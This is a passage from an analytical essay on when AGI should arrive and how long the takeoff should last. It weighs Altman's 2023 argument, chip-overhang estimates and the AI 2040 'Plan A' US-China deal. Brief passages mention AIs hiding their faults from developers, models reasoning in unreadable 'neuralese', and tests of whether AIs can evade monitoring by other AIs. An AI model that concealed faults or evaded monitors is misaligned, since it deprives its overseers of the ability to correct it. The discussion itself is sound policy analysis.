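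They gave similar reasons for thinking that an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely. In 2023 the few leading laboratories were all Western, and most openly supported safety work. Training took so much computing power that everyone knew who was doing it. Later there might be more laboratories, some Chinese or less cautious, and they would find it harder to agree to slow down. The overhang might also grow if chips suddenly improved, investment suddenly rose sharply, or a moratorium stopped large training runs while factories kept making chips.

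Time during the transition is valuable because researchers can experiment on powerful systems only once those systems exist, legislators mostly respond to technology they have already seen, and the public needs practice living with it. The writers were least sure that people could get through such a takeoff safely, because that depends on how hard alignment is.

They granted that a late AGI followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still, since people would have more time before AGI and just as much after it. On this account, an early AGI is a disadvantage worth accepting only if it makes the takeoff longer.

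### Whether an early start buys a longer takeoff

A commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can build AGI sooner, but if the takeoff is still fast, people have the least time of all. One of the post's writers agreed that nobody has direct control over takeoff speed.

Another commenter thought hurrying could still be a good bet and imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is very hard, so humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving if companies don't hurry and no chance if they do. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and hurrying raises the chance of survival from 5 to 50 percent. Averaged over both worlds, hurrying raises the chance from 3 to 25 percent. But this result depends on the guess that humanity is very unlikely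 to survive in the first world even if companies don't hurry. If hurrying in that world cut the chance of survival from 60 to 10 percent, the average would fall slightly, from 32.5 to 30 percent.

Other commenters gave estimates that suggest how valuable a longer takeoff would have to be to justify hurrying. One guessed that pausing for six months before takeoff would shorten it by about three months, so hurrying by six months might lengthen it by three. Another thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time beforehand. If both are right, hurrying is worthwhile even with a one in four chance of lengthening the takeoff, because the expected gain is equivalent to 7.5 months of early research and the loss is six. If time during takeoff is only twice as valuable, hurrying breaks even only if it is certain to lengthen the takeoff.

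One forum commenter tentatively preferred late AGI and a fast takeoff, the opposite of Altman's choice. The later date would allow more time to solve the technical problem, and competition would have less time to push companies into deploying unsafe models during a fast takeoff. The commenter agreed with Altman that early AGI tends to go with slower takeoffs, and that slow takeoffs let researchers learn by trial and error, but was more worried about competition. Someone replied that a slow takeoff could also produce frightening incidents that lead to better regulation. The commenter accepted this but didn't expect the benefit to outweigh the harm from extra competition.

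OpenAI's conduct also affects how easily companies can coordinate. A commenter on Altman's statement thought releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while making the race much worse. An early date helps only if the companies use the opportunity to coordinate. By December 2026, Moonshot's public models were only months behind the best American ones. The reconstruction predicted that rivals would multiply with time, but ChatGPT's success may have attracted some of them.

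Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping oil while promising to do an amazing job on climate change at some unspecified time in the future. This comparison is a reason to doubt that OpenAI would slow down when the time came, but it doesn't show that early AGI would make the takeoff faster.

### Computing power and overhang

"Overhang" can refer to the chips that already exist when AGI arrives or to how quickly companies could add more. The claim that early AGI means a smaller overhang uses the first sense, since fewer chips would exist. It can seem backwards to readers who have the second sense in mind, because the number of chips may be growing faster if AGI arrives early. In 2023, for example, companies could have spent far more on chips than they did, so they would have had plenty of room to expand if AGI had been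 built then.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's total stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, a two-year halt in training that did not restrict chip production would end with about six times as much computing power as it began with. At the 2023 rate, it would end with about 36 times as much.

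These figures support the warning about moratoria. Stopping training while chip production continues builds up an overhang, though a smaller one than growth in 2023 would have suggested.

They are much weaker support for hurrying. Companies buy most of these chips because AI is improving and customers pay for it, so slower progress in AI would probably also slow the growth in chips. Rapid growth in chips could also speed up an early takeoff. At the current rate, computing power would grow about sixfold during a two-year takeoff. A later takeoff would start with more chips, but if growth had slowed to 30 percent a year by the time AGI arrived, computing power would grow only 1.7-fold over the two years.

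Sales figures also miss some of the growth. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips run agents better. That capacity matters especially for takeoff because it limits how many AI researchers a company can run.

OpenAI's efforts to get more chips seemed to undercut its own argument, as a February 2024 forum post objected in its title, *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. If scarce computing power makes an early takeoff slow, adding to the supply removes part of the reason to hurry. OpenAI could reply that chips are not an overhang if companies use them immediately to train larger models. That is fair for jumps before AGI, but once AGI exists, companies could switch the same chips to running millions of copies of it.

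TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* reports that Altman has since written that "the takeoff has started." If he is right, it is too late to debate when the takeoff should begin, but people can still try to slow it down. The article also notes that a newer statement of OpenAI's principles mentions AGI only in passing.

### The US-China deal in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how governments might lengthen the transition. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

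Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them into data centres that each other's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would then set a shared ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use large numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.

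Plan A delays AGI and lengthens the transition to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that without the deal, AI in this scenario would have matched top experts in 2030, the same year as superintelligence. With the deal, it reaches that level in the mid-2030s. So about half of the ten-year delay to superintelligence comes before AGI, and the time between the two grows from less than a year to about five years.

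Capability rises in small steps because the deal bans using AI to automate AI research at full speed. Most improvement comes from training larger models rather than from better algorithms, partly because larger models can keep reasoning in text that people can read. Kokotajlo worries that developers in a race would switch to "neuralese," in which a model passes its thoughts forward as internal signals instead of words. If neuralese were five times as efficient, a company that refused to use it would be at a serious disadvantage in a race.

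Plan A deliberately increases the number of leaders and shrinks their leads. Companies have to publish how they train their models ("everything but the model weights," as Kokotajlo told Axios), but customers' conversations stay private. Because the companies can no longer keep research secrets or race ahead with automated research, firms in other countries catch up. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the countries would decide on regulation, since each could see what the others were building.

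With leads this small, no company has much slack. Time for safety work comes instead from everyone stopping together, as in Greenblatt's plan of the same name. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough if humans did all the research. He expects that developers would have to halt several times and sometimes retrain a model from the beginning. AIs could also hide their faults until it was too late. But he finds it plausible that developers could solve the problem in a few years if they had a billion expert-level AIs that worked honestly and thought a hundred times as fast as people. To get honest AIs, developers would first have other companies' AIs monitor each system and test whether it could evade them. They would then use experiments and better training data to make the AIs more honest. Like Altman, Kokotajlo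 therefore greatly values time when capable AIs already exist, but he doesn't think people have to hurry to get it.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to delay longer. Arms-control agreements often collapse, and a country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might build superintelligence in secret after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let much smaller groups train dangerous AI. Waiting also prolongs other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

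### Why output could double every year

Plan A slows the growth of AI's abilities far more than the growth of the economy. Once an AI can do any job as well as a top expert, companies can expand their workforce by making more chips and robots. Kokotajlo thinks this artificial workforce could double once or twice a year.

Suppose that human workers produce 100 units of output a year and AIs produce one, that human output stays constant, and that AI output doubles every year. Total output grows by only 1 percent in the first year, from 101 to 102. It grows by 56 percent in the eighth year and by 91 percent in the eleventh, because by then AIs produce nearly everything. This doesn't require the AIs to become any cleverer. The example leaves out shortages of land, energy or materials, which could slow the growth.

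In the scenario, annual growth reaches about 85 percent in 2032–33. Governments fear that faster growth would be destabilising, so they limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots and selling permits for them. The revenue pays for a dividend to citizens, which is important because only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37.

If growth sped up suddenly enough, this takeoff could count as fast under Christiano's test, even with about five years between AGI and superintelligence.

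The growth forecast is one of the scenario's weaker parts. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the forecast overly optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would still make sense if growth were much slower. A verified limit on AI capability could be useful whether output grew by 5 percent or 100 percent a year.

### What happens if the deal breaks down

The added chips are useful for safety research, but they could make a later race much faster. Tom Davidson calls them "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, the world's AI computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would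 take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

The hundredfold increase by 2033 requires computing power to grow about fivefold a year, twice the rate that Epoch AI found in chip sales. At 2.5-fold a year, it would grow only about 16-fold in three years, and the year-long explosion would take nearly eight weeks, which is still much faster than if there had never been a deal.

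Unused algorithms would add to the overhang. Companies could discover and publish methods the deal forbade them to use, and a country that broke the deal could apply them all at once. Progress made in small steps during the pause could therefore end in a very large jump.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction." The United States would put its data centres in a place such as Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in a place such as Canada, where the United States could do the same. Chips would also need regular permission from the rival country to keep running. If either side cheated, both would lose the computing power they had built since the deal.

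Davidson doubts that this threat would work. The victim would have to detect cheating and respond almost at once, because a delay of even a few days could let the cheater finish its intelligence explosion. It would also have to be willing to respond. Fear of retaliation could deter each side from destroying the other's data centres, as it deters nuclear attacks. Preventing rapid rebuilding would also require destroying chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

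How much the possibility of a breakdown matters depends on the danger without a deal. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if the deal holds and 90 percent if it breaks down. If the risk without a deal would have been 60 percent, making one lowers the risk as long as the chance of a breakdown is below about 65 percent. If it would have been only 10 percent, the chance of a breakdown has to be below about 6 percent. Davidson makes the same point with an extreme case in which an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, so speeding it up can't make things much worse.

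He would start by freezing the supply of chips and improving AI slowly through software. This would leave less computing power for a race if the deal failed, and governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them. But software is easier to steal or copy than data centres, and the resulting models might be harder to understand. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, another commenter proposed a similar "Plan A*" that would restrict chips without trying to stop progress in algorithms. They thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

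Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. Publishing research would remove much of the American lead in algorithms, and China would nearly catch up in computing power. Even if Plan A broke down and both countries destroyed their new data centres, China would keep what it had learned. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance, and he is sympathetic to it overall.

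### Halting completely, or not slowing at all

Nate Soares prefers what the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, for "shut it all down." It would ban new AIs but let people keep using existing ones. According to Mowshowitz, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. Soares thinks people who do alignment research with AI help will probably reach wrong answers and go ahead anyway. He hopes that attempting Plan A would produce enough alarming evidence to persuade governments to switch to a shutdown.

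The AI Futures Project decided against Plan S mainly because it expects a total ban to be unstable, but one of its members wrote in the discussion that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

A commenter there objected that Plan A lets researchers keep publishing. If one of them published an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, inspecting giant data centres would no longer help. The commenter wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Another commenter pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would still know about such an algorithm, and each could run it secretly. Restrictions on publishing would also make it harder for the public to judge whether a company's AI was safe.

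Plan A could fail even if everyone complied and the auditors did their work well. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article thinks that millions of AIs as capable as top experts would inevitably produce superintelligence if they worked for years. If so, the pause would end long before 2040.

Other critics see no need to slow down because they don't expect superintelligence soon. One of them, the technology writer Ramez Naam, also thinks that the proposed controls on computing are likely to lead to authoritarianism, even though that isn't the intention. Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A would be a serious mistake if superintelligence were still decades away. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, doesn't know whether it is. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and become much more open to a pause if enough of them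 appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would honour the agreement, since AI developers have already crossed many supposed red lines.

### The scenario is not the policy

In the scenario, the deal holds and superintelligence arrives safely in 2040. A government that adopted Plan A as its policy could not count on either. China might refuse to sign, a later president might withdraw, or auditors might miss a hidden data centre. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does.

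Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who gave feedback on drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts of the scenario are goals and which are there for realism. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, similarly thinks that mixing description, prediction and recommendation in one detailed story can create a false sense of coherence, according to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. The AI Futures Project agrees that events will never follow the plan exactly, but still considers the planning valuable.

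The gap between scenario and policy is clearest when the two countries disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying data centres. In reply, one of the scenario's authors invited suggestions for a better structure, but thought that even a loose agreement, with countries handling problems case by case, would be a significant improvement. That may be true, but a policy also has to work when case-by-case bargaining goes badly.

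Altman's four combinations have the same limitation. He ranked futures by safety, but a company has to choose between actions. Hurrying could lead to the early, slow takeoff he considered safest, or to an early, fast one.

The table compares what each proposal aims for and how it could go wrong.

| Variable | Altman's 2023 argument | Plan A | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | Early AGI | Mid-2030s instead of 2030 | Hurrying loses time for preparation; a long delay gives the deal more time to collapse |
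| Duration | Longer, through a small overhang and coordination | About five years instead of less than one | Early AGI may still take off fast; a broken deal could lead to a takeoff lasting days |
| Jumps | Smaller, through frequent releases and a small overhang | Smaller, through a shared ceiling on capability | Companies could suddenly apply spare chips or forbidden algorithms |
| Leaders | A few companies that can coordinate | Many companies in many countries | Early success attracts rivals; openness helps China catch up |
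| Slack | Companies agree to slow down at critical moments | Everyone pauses together, so nobody needs a lead | If the agreement fails, close rivals have no time to spare |

Even if a longer takeoff would be safer, both proposals could be mistakes. Plan A would lengthen the takeoff, but it would also narrow the American lead, spread powerful models to more countries and leave far more chips available for a race if the deal failed. Someone who wants five years between AGI and superintelligence could therefore support a freeze on chips and oppose Plan A, or support Plan A only if China and the United States could each prove within hours that the other was cheating.
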